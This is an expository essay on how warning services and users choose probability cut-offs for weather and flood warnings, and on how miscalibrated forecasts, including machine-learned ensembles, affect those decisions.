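Severe events are rare, but researchers can use hypothetical forecasts to study how people choose warning levels. Jenkins, Putra and colleagues (2022) did this in *Investigating the decision thresholds for impact-based warnings in South East Asia*. Forecasters and stakeholders from Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines read about impacts of heavy rain or river flooding with different likelihoods, and chose a warning level for each. Their choices generally agreed with the existing impact tables. Only the Philippine data allowed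 a comparison between forecasters and stakeholders, and there was no evidence that the two groups used different cut-offs. These results are mildly reassuring, although people may agree with an existing table just because they have learned it. Jenkins and colleagues recommend that services check these cut-offs regularly.

German emergency services agreed much less when researchers asked them for a number, the probability at which they would begin to prepare for an event. *Perception and Use of Uncertainty in Severe Weather Warnings* (Kox, 2018) reports their answers to an online survey from autumn 2012, first published in 2015. Of the 161 participants, 89 were firefighters, and most of the rest came from local and regional authorities.

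| Probability at which preparations would start | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 8% |
| 50 or 60% | 37% |
| 70 or 80% | 49% |
| 90% or higher | 6% |

No more than 37% of the participants chose the same cut-off. Taken literally, a cut-off of 70% means that the user considers a false alarm 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and it is hard to believe that a fire brigade facing a violent storm would think so. Kox points out that emergency services find it difficult to quantify the consequences of either mistake, and that the costs and benefits often fall on different organisations.

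The participants may also have had good reason to wait. Half of the organisations needed less than about three hours to start preparing, so they could hold off until the forecast became more certain. The survey also recorded only one probability without specifying an action, though a brigade might check its pumps at 20% and call in off-duty crews only at 70%. The survey shows that emergency services differ, but it is a poor guide to the cut-off any of them should use.

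People seem to adjust their cut-offs in the direction that costs imply. In a 2014 survey, Kox asked Berlin residents how likely bad weather would have to be before they acted to protect property. Their answers tended to be lower when the weather was more severe or the property more valuable.

The German weather service was later able to compare an answer given in a workshop with what users reported after a winter's experience. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes the service's work with road authorities, which have to decide three or four days ahead whether to put extra staff on standby for a weekend. The service chose this decision for the trial partly because no lives depended on it. A depot pays for idle staff if it schedules too many people, and pays more to call people in at short notice if it schedules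 too few.

The service explained the cost–loss model and had the participants play a simple economic game in which they decided whether to schedule staff. When asked for a cut-off, they agreed on a 10% chance of snow. The service had expected a higher figure, based on what it knew about the costs. The participants then used the forecasts at their depots for a winter, and 20 of them answered a follow-up survey. None reported scheduling extra staff at 10%, and their cut-offs were spread fairly evenly between 20% and 80%.

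The participants had first treated a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but later treated it as between four times and a quarter as bad. Fundel and colleagues suggest that road staff are used to avoiding risk because drivers' lives usually depend on them, and that decisions in a workshop have no real consequences. The later figures are probably closer to actual practice because they come from people who had real rotas to fill. But they are self-reported, and one winter with few unpleasant surprises could have led people to accept more risk than was justified. A service that holds a workshop should at least repeat the question after a season or two.

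The road staff strongly resisted using the cost–loss model for most of their other decisions because it seemed to put a price on a life. The workshop produced no costs even for the standby rota, where only money was involved, yet they had readily named a cut-off. Services may do better to ask users for a cut-off and then tell them which cost ratio it implies, so they can revise it.

### Humanitarian triggers and acting in vain

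Aid agencies increasingly arrange money and plans before a disaster and use them when a forecast reaches a trigger, a practice called anticipatory action. Some agencies choose the trigger by asking how often they are willing to act in vain.

*Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) draws on 28 survey replies and six interviews to study how the sector uses uncertain forecasts. Of the survey respondents, 22 said they used probability forecasts, as did all six interviewees. The study illustrates the choice of cut-off with a trigger of 75%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the event follows 75% of activations and the other 25% are in vain.

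25% is an upper limit, because some activations happen at probabilities above 75%. But an agency that watches the probability rise from day to day will often act soon after it passes 75%, so the true share should be close to 25%.

By the usual formula, a 75% trigger implies that acting in vain is three times as bad as failing to act in time. A humanitarian agency might accept that ratio if its fund is small, because money spent in vain is no longer there for the next flood. An agency that misses a disaster can also still send relief afterwards. The same trigger would be far too high for a cheap action such as checking the stock in a warehouse. Thompson and Gibbins suggest using less certain forecasts for cheap activities that the agency would hardly regret, such as programmes to raise awareness of the risk. An agency could, for example, check its supplies at 20% and hand out cash at 75%.

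Agencies cannot always wait for a high probability. Fast-moving hazards such as cyclones often leave only two or three days to act, so a plan that needs four days would come too late however well the agency chose its trigger. Thompson and Gibbins say an agency can speed up the operation, accept a lower probability, or improve the forecast. Only the second option changes the cut-off, and it leads to more actions in vain.

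Many respondents described triggers that had fired wrongly or failed to fire, and how hard this was to explain to others. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the term "false alarm" because it makes an unavoidable part of the system sound like a fault. Agreeing beforehand on a tolerable share of activations in vain should help. If each activation has a 25% chance of being in vain, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four activations will be in vain, so donors who have accepted the 25% should not be surprised when it happens.

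The tolerable share still depends on whom the agency asks. Thompson and Gibbins say that financial and operational partners have different priorities, but their respondents were not a representative sample of either group. Only one was a donor and one a beneficiary. A family that would receive cash before a flood might accept far more payments in vain than the organisation that funds them.

### One forecast for two flights

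Airlines can state their costs more easily than a fire brigade can, so researchers can compare forecasters' habits with the cut-off those costs imply. Keith and Mason did this for Australian airports in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*. Airlines use airport forecasts to decide how much fuel to load. If cloud or poor visibility may close the destination, the aircraft needs enough fuel to wait or land elsewhere.

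Forecasters at three centres made their normal yes-or-no forecasts and also recorded how confident they were that conditions would fall below the minimum. Keith and Mason estimated the forecasters' cut-offs from their hits and false alarms, using the two bell curves of signal detection theory. The Melbourne forecasters in effect predicted bad conditions once they thought them 2% likely. Keith and Mason attribute this caution to how the forecasters saw the consequences of a miss.

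The airline Qantas supplied its costs for a flight from Singapore to Melbourne. A false alarm cost $1,390 and a miss $10,535, so the right cut-off was 1,390 / (1,390 + 10,535), or 11.7%. With the forecasters' actual cut-off, mistakes cost an average of $231 per flight. A cut-off of 11.7% would have reduced this to $128 with the same forecasts.

For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, however, the forecasters were not cautious enough. The costs for that flight implied a cut-off of only 0.8%, which means that a miss was about 124 times as bad as a false alarm. The next table applies Keith and Mason's model to both flights, assuming that both rely on equally skilful forecasts. It gives the average cost of mistakes as a multiple of the lowest cost that each flight could achieve.

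| Cut-off | Flight from Singapore | Flight from Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 11.7% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The ideal cut-off for one flight is expensive for the other. The forecasters' 2% is a fairly good compromise, though ideal for neither. Keith and Mason propose publishing the probability and letting each airline apply its own cut-off.

### Who loses from a common cut-off

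Users of public warnings differ even more than two flights do. For example, a care home might spend €5,000 to move its residents upstairs before a flood, while a factory might lose €50,000 by stopping production to protect its machines. If each would lose €100,000 in an unprepared flood, their cost–loss ratios are 5% and 50%. In this example, the service warns when the probability of a flood reaches 20%, and both users do whatever it tells them.

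| Forecast | Alert? | User | Expected cost of following the service | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | No | Care home | €12,000 | €5,000 |
| 12% | No | Factory | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| 30% | Yes | Care home | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 30% | Yes | Factory | €50,000 | €30,000 |

The service gives the care home no warning at 12%, when the home should act, and tells the factory to stop work at 30%, when carrying on would be cheaper on average. Moving the cut-off helps one user and harms the other. Better consultation cannot remove this conflict, because both users have stated their costs correctly.

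If the service wants the lowest total cost, it can add up the regrets of all its users:

common cut-off = total F / (total F + total M).

For one care home and one factory, a false alarm causes €55,000 of total regret and a miss causes €145,000, so the common cut-off is 27.5%. With ten care homes and one factory, it falls to 9%. The cut-off therefore depends on who is in the warning area and how much they stand to lose. It can also be unfair, because the formula counts a euro lost by a poor household the same as a euro lost by a large firm.

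In the German survey, 45% of the participants wanted to start preparing before the probability reached 70%, so a single cut-off at 70% would warn them too late. Fundel and colleagues report that about 30% chose exactly 50%, so a warning at that level would be earlier than roughly 60% wanted and later than 8% did.

An early warning usually does less harm than a late one if users are free to ignore it. The factory could ignore the warning at 30% and lose nothing, provided that it knows the probability and its insurer or regulator doesn't require it to act on the warning colour. The care home can't make that choice at 12%, because it hasn't received a warning. This favours a lower cut-off for public warnings than the formula suggests, although frequent warnings that people ignore also reduce trust.

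### Tailored alerts and published probabilities

One remedy is to give each user an alert at their own cut-off. Ambühl proposes that the client supply its climate, likely damage and costs, and that the warning service supply its skill at each probability cut-off. Together, these determine the best cut-off for that client. The service and client could then sign an agreement about performance.

Tailored cut-offs suit organisations that know their costs and make the same decision often. According to Fundel and colleagues, Germany's four electricity grid operators make too many weather-dependent decisions to convert probabilities by hand, so they need software to do it. Households have neither the cost figures nor the software. Tailoring can also confuse people if two neighbours receive different alerts for the same storm. Emergency workers in Kox's survey already listed conflicts between official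 warnings and other information as a problem.

A set of warning levels can provide some of the same benefit. On the illustrative ladder with cut-offs at 10, 25 and 50%, the care home could act at yellow and the factory at red. Each would then act at or near its own cut-off, and the service would not need to know anything about either of them. This works only if the colour stands for the probability of one fixed event, which it does not in a likelihood–impact matrix.

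Publishing the probability beside the colour lets users choose their own cut-off. The German weather service built a version of its warning system for emergency managers that shows the chance of passing each warning threshold up to 48 hours ahead. Official warnings come at most 12 hours ahead. During two storms in October 2017, the managers opened the map of probabilities more often than any other display. In a survey of 100 users, 88% wanted to keep receiving the forecasts. These results show that professionals will look at probabilities during a real storm, but not that they made better decisions with them.

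In the 2012 survey, 85% of participants also said they needed definite figures for their work, such as an expected amount of rain or wind speed. This is a reason to issue the probability together with a plain warning.

Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability because people interpret them differently. The same survey asked what probability people associated with the terms in the weather service's seven-day forecast. The average answers were 37% for "possible", 58% for "likely" and 79% for "very likely", but the answers for each term covered almost the whole scale. A user with a cut-off of 20% therefore cannot tell from the word "possible" whether to act.

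Even so, giving the probability as a number may not change how people respond on average. *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public?* (Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut, 2022) found that people responded the same way to probabilities in words and in figures. Telling them how low the probability usually is when a weather service issues a warning helped more, making them view warnings more favourably, especially those with a low probability. A person who thinks of 20% as "probably not" may take it more seriously after learning that services often warn at that level.

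In *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, Mu, Kaplan and Dankers had 341 students decide over 60 rounds whether to pay to move goods into a warehouse before a possible storm. The students' earnings depended on their choices. One group saw only the colour of the warning, another saw the colour and the matrix behind it, and a third saw the exact cell of the matrix. More information usually helped and increased trust in the warnings, but it did not always lead to higher earnings. The students never saw percentages, even though the likelihood rows stood for 20, 40, 60 and 80%, so the experiment is a better test of showing people the matrix than of giving them a probability to compare with their own cut-off.

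### How people read yellow and amber

Users need to know what a colour means before they can choose their own response to it. *Using categories to communicate risk information*, a March 2026 briefing from Leeds University Business School on a series of studies, reports that most UK residents know that yellow, amber and red indicate increasing risk, but a notable minority confuse the risk levels that yellow and amber imply. Red produces high concern, high trust and a strong intention to act, whatever else the warning says.

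People differ most in how they interpret yellow warnings. The researchers suggest that this is because people have seen very different weather follow them. The British matrix makes such a range of weather almost inevitable.

People tend to be more concerned about an amber warning for probable, moderate impacts than about one for unlikely, severe impacts. They may be right if the moderate event has the larger expected loss for them. But if the service chose amber because the rare event justified equally serious precautions, some people will do too little. Stating that an event is unlikely can also reduce both the perceived risk and trust in the forecast.

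This makes it harder to recommend publishing probabilities without qualification. If a service leaves out a low probability, the factory can't judge whether to stop work, but if the service states it, the care home may relax. The results from Schulze and colleagues suggest adding a point of comparison, for example that the service normally warns for such floods at 10%. Leeds University Business School recommends that warnings of unlikely but severe events include concrete instructions, such as to keep checking for updates when there is no need to act yet. Both additions fit in a sentence. The comparison explains why the service has warned at all, and the instruction tells people who will never calculate a cut-off what to do.

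### Who should choose

Many volcanologists hold that scientists should estimate how likely an eruption is and leave the decision to evacuate to civil authorities. Scientists can interpret tremors and gas emissions, but they have no special knowledge of what it would cost to empty a town, and they were not elected to weigh that cost against lives. Separating the two roles also protects the probability estimate. A scientist who fears being blamed for a missed eruption may raise the estimate from 5 to 10%, and a mayor with the same fear may then count it a second time by evacuating at a lower cut-off.

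Fundel and colleagues argue similarly that weather forecasters know less about users' decisions than the users do, yet must decide for them when issuing a plain yes-or-no warning. Keith and Mason's results support this, since the Melbourne forecasters could not tell from the weather that one flight needed a cut-off of 0.8% and another 11.7%.

The separation is harder to maintain for everyday warnings. A mayor can help decide what to do about a volcano that has been restless for weeks, but not about every thunderstorm, so somebody has to set the cut-off in advance. Some users would also rather not choose. English flood officers have pointed out that a local council can more easily justify paying staff to stand by when official forecasters say a flood is coming. If the council receives only a probability, critics can blame it for wasting money when the river stays low and for doing too little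 when the river floods.

A service can give such users a default while leaving the choice to the people who bear the consequences. In the river town, the residents or their council would set the ratios, and the forecasters would supply the probabilities and apply the rule. The service would publicly explain that it issues a red warning at 20% because the town considers a missed 6 m flood four times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation. Residents who disagree could then challenge that ratio, and a business with different costs could tell when to depart from the official advice.

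## What miscalibrated probabilities cost

A town that sets a 20% cut-off for its red flood warning relies on floods happening about 20% of the time when forecasters give that probability. Forecast probabilities are often wrong, and in Devon correcting them reduced losses for hypothetical users. But many errors cause no losses because they don't change what anyone does.

### Errors that change the decision

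Suppose the contractor's covers and pumps now cost €20,000 a day and still prevent a loss of €100,000, so the cut-off is 20%. When the forecaster states 30%, the contractor protects the site. If the rain follows only 15% of such forecasts, doing nothing would have cost €15,000 on average, so the contractor wastes an average of €5,000 each time.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the general result. If the stated probability and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, then

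regret = L × |true frequency − C / L|.

If the stated probability and the true frequency lie on the same side of the cut-off, the regret is zero. The true frequency is how often the event follows forecasts with that stated probability. When protection prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents.

| Stated probability | True frequency | What the contractor does | Better choice | Regret per forecast |
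|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Protect | Do nothing | €5,000 |
| 30% | 5% | Protect | Do nothing | €15,000 |
| 60% | 35% | Protect | Protect | €0 |
| 10% | 40% | Do nothing | Protect | €20,000 |

The forecast of 60% when the true risk is 35% and the forecast of 30% when the true risk is 5% both overstate the risk by 25 points. The 60% forecast does no harm, because the site is still worth protecting at a 35% risk.

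When the cut-off is low, understating a risk can cost far more than overstating it. At worst, an overstated probability leads this contractor to waste €20,000 on protection on a day with no risk of rain. An understated one can lead the contractor to leave the site open when rain is certain, which costs €80,000 more than protecting it.

Small errors also matter if they are frequent and fall near someone's cut-off. The forecaster in the 1,000 invented forecasts stated 3% when the true frequency was 5%, and 70% when it was 65%. Neither error affects a contractor with a 20% cut-off. But a user with the same €100,000 at stake and a cut-off of 4% would leave it unprotected on all 700 of the 3% days. The regret is €1,000 a day, or €700,000 in total.

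A general measure of calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much the error harms a particular user's decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection software, using six models, 14 sets of text and 11 cut-offs between 1% and 99%. Their formula accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped, while four standard measures of calibration error accounted for very little. A warning service should check its probabilities near its cut-offs before the rest of the scale.

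In bad cases a user would do better without the forecast. Rothblum and Yona cite Collins and Altman's study of British patients, which found that the Framingham score overstated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. At cut-offs of around 20% and higher, the score was harmful in the sense used in decision curve analysis, meaning that treating everyone or treating no one would have given a better result.

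### Recalibrating or moving the cut-off

A service that has kept its past forecasts can plot a calibration curve, which shows the observed frequency against the stated probability. The next table gives an invented example for a forecaster who overstates the risk throughout. It applies the contractor's 20% cut-off first to the stated probability and then to the observed frequency.

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | Decision from the stated probability | Decision from the observed frequency | Regret from using the stated probability |
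|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Do nothing | Do nothing | €0 |
| 20% | 9% | Protect | Do nothing | €11,000 |
| 30% | 15% | Protect | Do nothing | €5,000 |
| 40% | 22% | Protect | Protect | €0 |
| 60% | 35% | Protect | Protect | €0 |

One fix is to recalibrate by replacing each stated probability with its observed frequency, and to keep the cut-off at 20%. The other is to leave the probabilities alone and act only when the forecaster states 40% or more. Both lead to protection on the same days.

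The two cures are equivalent because the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Once the observed frequency passes 20%, it stays above 20%, so a single cut-off on the stated probability separates the days that warrant action from the rest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that under this condition the right shift in the cut-off removes all the regret due to miscalibration. They also note that both cures take the same amount of work, since the service has to estimate the calibration curve either way.

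Moving a cut-off corrects one service's alerts at one warning level, and every further level needs its own correction. Recalibrating the probabilities also corrects them for other users, such as an airline or a care home, that apply their own cut-offs. A service must not apply both corrections. If its forecasters have learned from experience to wait for a stated 40%, and the computing department then recalibrates the probabilities without telling them, they will wait for a true 40% and miss events that they used to catch.

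Real calibration curves sometimes fall as the stated probability rises. Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared the National Weather Service's rain probabilities with those of private forecasters, including The Weather Channel (TWC), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. Their table *TWC Central* covers 289,030 TWC forecasts for seven central states between November 2008 and October 2010. Among the forecasts made seven days ahead, rain followed 45% of those that stated 40%, 30% of those that stated 50%, and 53% of those that stated 60%.

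A user with a cut-off of 40% should act on the first and third of these but not on the 50%. No single cut-off on the stated scale does that, but recalibration does. The Weather Channel seldom stated 50%, so the dip may be partly chance. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, assumes that the true curve never falls, so it averages out such dips. In the hate-speech tests, it improved decisions more than any other recalibration method tested, including some that were much more complex.

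### One stated probability, several true risks

Neither recalibration nor a new cut-off helps when a forecaster gives the same probability to cases whose true risks differ. Suppose a forecaster states a 30% chance of rain for both slow-moving fronts, whose true risk is 50%, and scattered showers, whose true risk is 10%. If the two are equally common, rain follows 30% of these forecasts, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The contractor protects the site every time and wastes €10,000 on each shower forecast, or €5,000 per forecast on average. Recalibration would leave the 30% unchanged, and any new cut-off would treat fronts and showers alike.

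Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation in true risk among such cases the "grouping loss". It does the most harm when the average is close to the cut-off. The next table shows this for a fixed gap of 40 points between the two kinds of weather.

| Stated probability, correct on average | True risks | Average regret per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% and 40% | €10,000 |
| 30% | 10% and 50% | €5,000 |
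| 40% | 20% and 60% | €0 |

When The Weather Channel forecast a 60% chance of rain, it rained 44% of the time across all lead times. The figure was 71% for forecasts issued six days ahead, 38% for eight days and 34% for nine. A user who replaced every 60% with 44% would still underestimate the chance of rain six days ahead and overestimate it eight and nine days ahead.

The remedy is to recalibrate separately for each kind of case, here for each lead time. This works only if the service can tell the kinds apart and has enough past forecasts of each. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried a version that divides the cases automatically. It improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration did, but less than retraining part of the model or adding a second model on top of it. One of these stronger methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression, so the team suggests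 first estimating the regret from grouping, to see whether the gain would justify the extra computing time.

### Two rain forecasts in New South Wales

Taggart and colleagues measured how miscalibration affected a realistic warning rule. They compared the Bureau of Meteorology's official rainfall forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand, with an automated forecast that combines several weather models. The data were daily forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years from April 2019. A hypothetical service warned of heavy rain if the chance of more than 50 mm exceeded 25%, and of very heavy rain if the chance of more than 100 mm exceeded 25%.

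Applying the same directive to the two forecasts produced very different warnings. These are the counts for forecasts one day ahead, with both warning levels combined.

| | Official forecast | Automated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 877 | 433 |
| Hits, out of 524 events | 346 | 228 |
| False alarms | 531 | 205 |
| Cut-off that would have worked best | 34% | 16% |
| Improvement in score from using it | 7% | 3% |

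The official forecast overstated the chance of heavy rain and the automated one understated it. A town that switched from the official forecast to the automated one without changing its warning rule would have had about half as many warnings. Yet the two did almost equally well on a score that weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm, in line with the 25% cut-off. False alarms worsened the official forecast's score about as much as misses worsened the automated one's, and the small difference between the two scores was not statistically significant.

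The gains of 7 and 3% are modest for such large shifts in the cut-off. Moving the official cut-off from 25 to 34% changes the decision only for forecasts between those values, and for most of them the true risk was probably close enough to 25% that the regret formula gives a small regret.

Even these gains are somewhat overstated, because Taggart and colleagues chose the best cut-offs from the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. They report that the official forecast's gain was statistically significant, but their test does not account for choosing the cut-offs this way. However, they used one adjustment for every site and both rainfall amounts, so a service that corrected dry inland towns and wet coastal ones separately might gain more. Rain exceeded 100 mm on only 114 of 78,713 occasions, so there is only about one event per site for working out such a correction.

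### When the direction of the error is unknown

The adjustments in New South Wales depended on knowing which way each forecast erred. A service that uses a new model, or extends an old one to a new region, may not know this, and standard tests can also mislead it. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes a simulated ensemble whose spread, the amount its members differed from each other, was smaller than the typical forecast error. Every member was too far from the long-term average, and the correct repair moved them closer to it, which reduced the spread further. Meteorologists usually take such a small spread as a sign that an ensemble needs more, but widening this one would have made it worse.

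Rothblum and Yona propose a cut-off for a user who knows only how large the error may be. For each possible cut-off, they find the largest regret that any error of that size could cause, then choose the cut-off where that regret is smallest.

If a user has €100,000 at stake and protection costs €7,000, the ideal cut-off is 7%. In this example, any stated probability may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

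| Cut-off in use | Worst regret from doing nothing | Worst regret from acting | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €13,000 (true risk 20%) | €7,000 (true risk 0%) | €13,000 |
| 7% | €10,000 (true risk 17%) | €7,000 (true risk 0%) | €10,000 |
| 4% | €7,000 (true risk 14%) | €7,000 (true risk 0%) | €7,000 |
| 2% | €5,000 (true risk 12%) | €7,000 (true risk 0%) | €7,000 |

The best choice is 4%. Lower cut-offs have the same worst case, because unnecessary protection can never waste more than its price, but they make the user act more often. For an ideal cut-off between half the maximum error and the whole of it, the formula is

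adjusted cut-off = 2 × ideal cut-off − maximum error,

or 2 × 7 − 10 = 4%.

An ideal cut-off between 10 and 90% needs no adjustment. With a cut-off of 20%, for example, an error of 10 points can cost at most €10,000 in either direction, so there is no reason to raise or lower it. Cut-offs below 10% move down and those above 90% move up, from 93% to 96%, for example. If the ideal cut-off is 5% or less, the adjusted cut-off is zero and the user should protect every day.

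That last result shows how pessimistic the method is. Its worst case is a forecaster who states the same probability every day and is always wrong by the full 10 points in the most harmful direction, which is rare in practice. The cut-off is even more cautious if 10 points is only the average error, because a small average can include very large errors in a few cases. The cut-off then falls from 7% to 1%, the lowest step on a scale of whole percentages.

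Rothblum and Yona tested their cut-offs on data from two trials involving 2,159 people with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a model of the risk of death to some of the patients and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over ideal cut-offs from 0 to 100%. When they fitted the model to only a small share of the patients, its probabilities were less reliable and the cautious cut-offs gave better decisions than the ideal ones. With more patients the model improved, and cautious cut-offs that assumed a large error then made decisions considerably worse.

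They found a stronger case for caution when patients differed from those the model covered. The model did not account for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen before or on admission to hospital, and its calibration was much worse for patients who had it. For these patients, some ideal cut-offs gave worse results than ignoring the model. Cautious cut-offs that allowed for an average error of 20 points removed almost all of this harm.

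The size of the assumed error therefore needs as much evidence as the cut-off. Rothblum and Yona found that basing it on the largest error anywhere on the scale often made decisions worse, even when they used the model's actual largest error. That error came from the few high-risk patients, and allowing for it changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the model worked well. A warning service with several years of forecasts should estimate its errors near the cut-off and correct them. Worst-case cut-offs are better suited to a new model's first season.

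### Padding the chance of rain

Forecasters can also overstate a probability on purpose. Someone who gets wet after a forecast of 5% may complain, but few people complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so stating 20% is safer for the forecaster. The Weather Channel is a well-known suspect. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of its forecasts for 42 American locations, issued from November 2004 to January 2006. It gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions.

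By the regret formula, this bias hurts only people whose cut-offs lie between 5.5 and 20%. The original contractor, with a cut-off of 10% and €100,000 at stake, would waste €4,500 each time. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is at least 50% would lose nothing. The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts from 40 to 90% were well calibrated.

The study does not show that anyone deliberately inflated the probabilities. Bickel and Kim, who worked with a meteorologist at the company to understand its procedure, suspect that the editing software caused the problem. Forecasters there changed probabilities only indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. It counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it apparently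 treated 5% and 20% as much the same. Bickel and colleagues later blamed the company's "forecasting policies and tools" for its results, which could include a deliberate policy but does not establish that there was one.

Removing the forecasters would not have solved the problem, because forecasts for more than six days ahead, which they rarely adjusted, were worse. About a quarter of the computer's eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain, and simply quoting the long-term frequency of rain would have produced smaller errors on average.

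Padding probabilities is a poor way to make warnings more cautious, whatever the reason for it. Users can allow for a constant bias by moving their cut-offs if they know about it, but The Weather Channel's same-day bias averaged 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the other months. A user who had learned to correct for the summer bias would have corrected too much in winter. Padding also counts the fear of a miss twice if users have already chosen a low cut-off to avoid misses, as happens when the volcano scientist raises an estimate. A service that wants to warn earlier can lower its cut-off and tell users, without changing the probabilities.

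### Rare events and the German rain forecast

Calibration is hardest to check for the events that matter most. Bickel and Kim use a standard formula for how far an observed frequency may stray from a correct forecast by chance. In 99% of cases, it will lie within

2.58 × √(f(1 − f) / N)

of the stated probability f, where N is the number of forecasts. With 100 forecasts of 20%, the margin is about 10 points, so anything from 10 to 30% is compatible with good calibration. To reduce the margin to 5 points takes about 425 forecasts. A town that gets ten such forecasts a year would wait more than 40 years for them. A user with a cut-off of 2% who wants to know that figure to within one point needs about 1,300 forecasts, and more if a single storm accounts for several of them.

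Rarity also makes it hard to judge a model by its warnings. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) describes a model that predicts how many faults bad weather will cause in each district of a power network. The paper argues that red events are so rare in some districts that classing a few of them as amber need not mean the model has failed, because its estimated probability of red may still have been informative. This is a fair point, but so few events cannot show that the model works either.

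Services usually respond by pooling data from different places and years. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) describes how the German weather service did this for heavy rain. At a single German rain gauge, more than 25 mm falls in an hour about once every 4.3 years, and many cloudbursts miss the gauges. Hess therefore used radar and redefined the event. The new product forecasts the amount of rain exceeded over 5% of the area within 40 km of a point.

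A statistical model first converts the service's ensemble forecast into an expected amount of rain. A second step turns that amount into a probability of passing each severity threshold. For thresholds of 5 mm an hour and above, Hess fitted this second step to all 399 stations together, using 13 years of forecasts. Pooling the stations provides more cases of heavy rain for the fit, but it can hide differences between stations.

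In tests on the year 2024, the new probabilities were more reliable than the raw ensemble's, but those above 5% were still too high. Very low probabilities were too low, which offset this and made the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain almost exactly. A service that checked only the average would have missed both errors. Hess could test calibration properly only at 5 mm an hour, which occurs about every 11 days under the product's definition, so the results provide little evidence about the downpours that lead to serious warnings.

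Forecasters who tried the calibrated product in the summers of 2023 and 2024 found it useful in some situations but complained that calibration lowered the probabilities too much. They did not always see what it added to the uncorrected forecasts. Hess finds this understandable because forecasters concentrate on extreme events and fear missing one. However, the uncorrected product sometimes gave a 100% chance of rain where none fell, and the calibrated product rightly gave a lower probability in those cases.

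Judging forecasts only by the days on which something extreme happened favours whoever overstates the risk most, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The forecasters may still have had a practical reason to complain. If they were used to acting on an uncorrected 50% that really meant 25%, the new product would show 25% on the same day, and that would look weaker to them until somebody told them to lower their cut-off.

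Hess accepts one of their criticisms. An intense storm often covers less than 5% of the 40 km circle, so the product's definition of the event excludes it. If the definition used the amount exceeded over 1% of the area instead, an event of 25 mm an hour would be about 12 times as frequent, occurring about once every four months. The probabilities would rise and could remain calibrated, because they would describe a different event. But calibration cannot add information. On 27 June 2024 the product missed the most intense rain on Germany's north coast, because the ensemble behind it had shown no sign of any.

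### Machine-learned forecasts of extremes

Weather models that learn from past data now produce their own ensembles, and many users will apply cut-offs to them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures worldwide in 2022. It counts a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017.

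| Forecast | Records observed for every 100 forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 94–96 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 148 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 72 | 9–16% |

The last two rows show how a correction can overshoot. ECMWF's raw ensemble underestimated the probability of records. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts of all temperatures, overestimated it, probably because it assumed a bell curve with too much probability at the hot end. If the errors were the same all along the scale, a forecast of 20% would mean an actual chance of about 30% from the raw ensemble and 14% from the corrected one. A user with a cut-off between 14% and 30% would get the wrong advice from one of the two forecasts.

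The two machine-learned models came close to the ideal of 100, which is good evidence that they do not systematically understate extreme heat. Some earlier studies had suggested otherwise, but Wessel and colleagues argue that those studies compared different kinds of forecast. A model that gives a single forecast by aiming for the average outcome smooths out extremes, while a single run of a physics-based model does not.

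But a ratio near 100 is an average, like the one that hid the errors in the German rain product, and does not prove that each stated probability is right. The results also depend on the data used to establish what happened. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained about 796,000 and 623,000 records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the machine-learned models still did better than ECMWF's ensemble, but about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the machine-learned ensembles had predicted. Those ensembles implied a probability of zero for these temperatures, so no cut-off could have produced an alert.

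Results for heat may not carry over to storms. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) compares StormScope, a machine-learned ensemble, with a physics-based ensemble for predicting strong radar echoes. StormScope was better calibrated for the first two hours. In the third hour both ensembles had too little spread, which usually means that high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of heat waves, freezes, storms and cyclones for comparing models. It includes some marginal cases so that a model cannot do well just by predicting extremes everywhere. The first release scores only single-valued forecasts, so its rankings do not measure how well calibrated a model's probabilities are.

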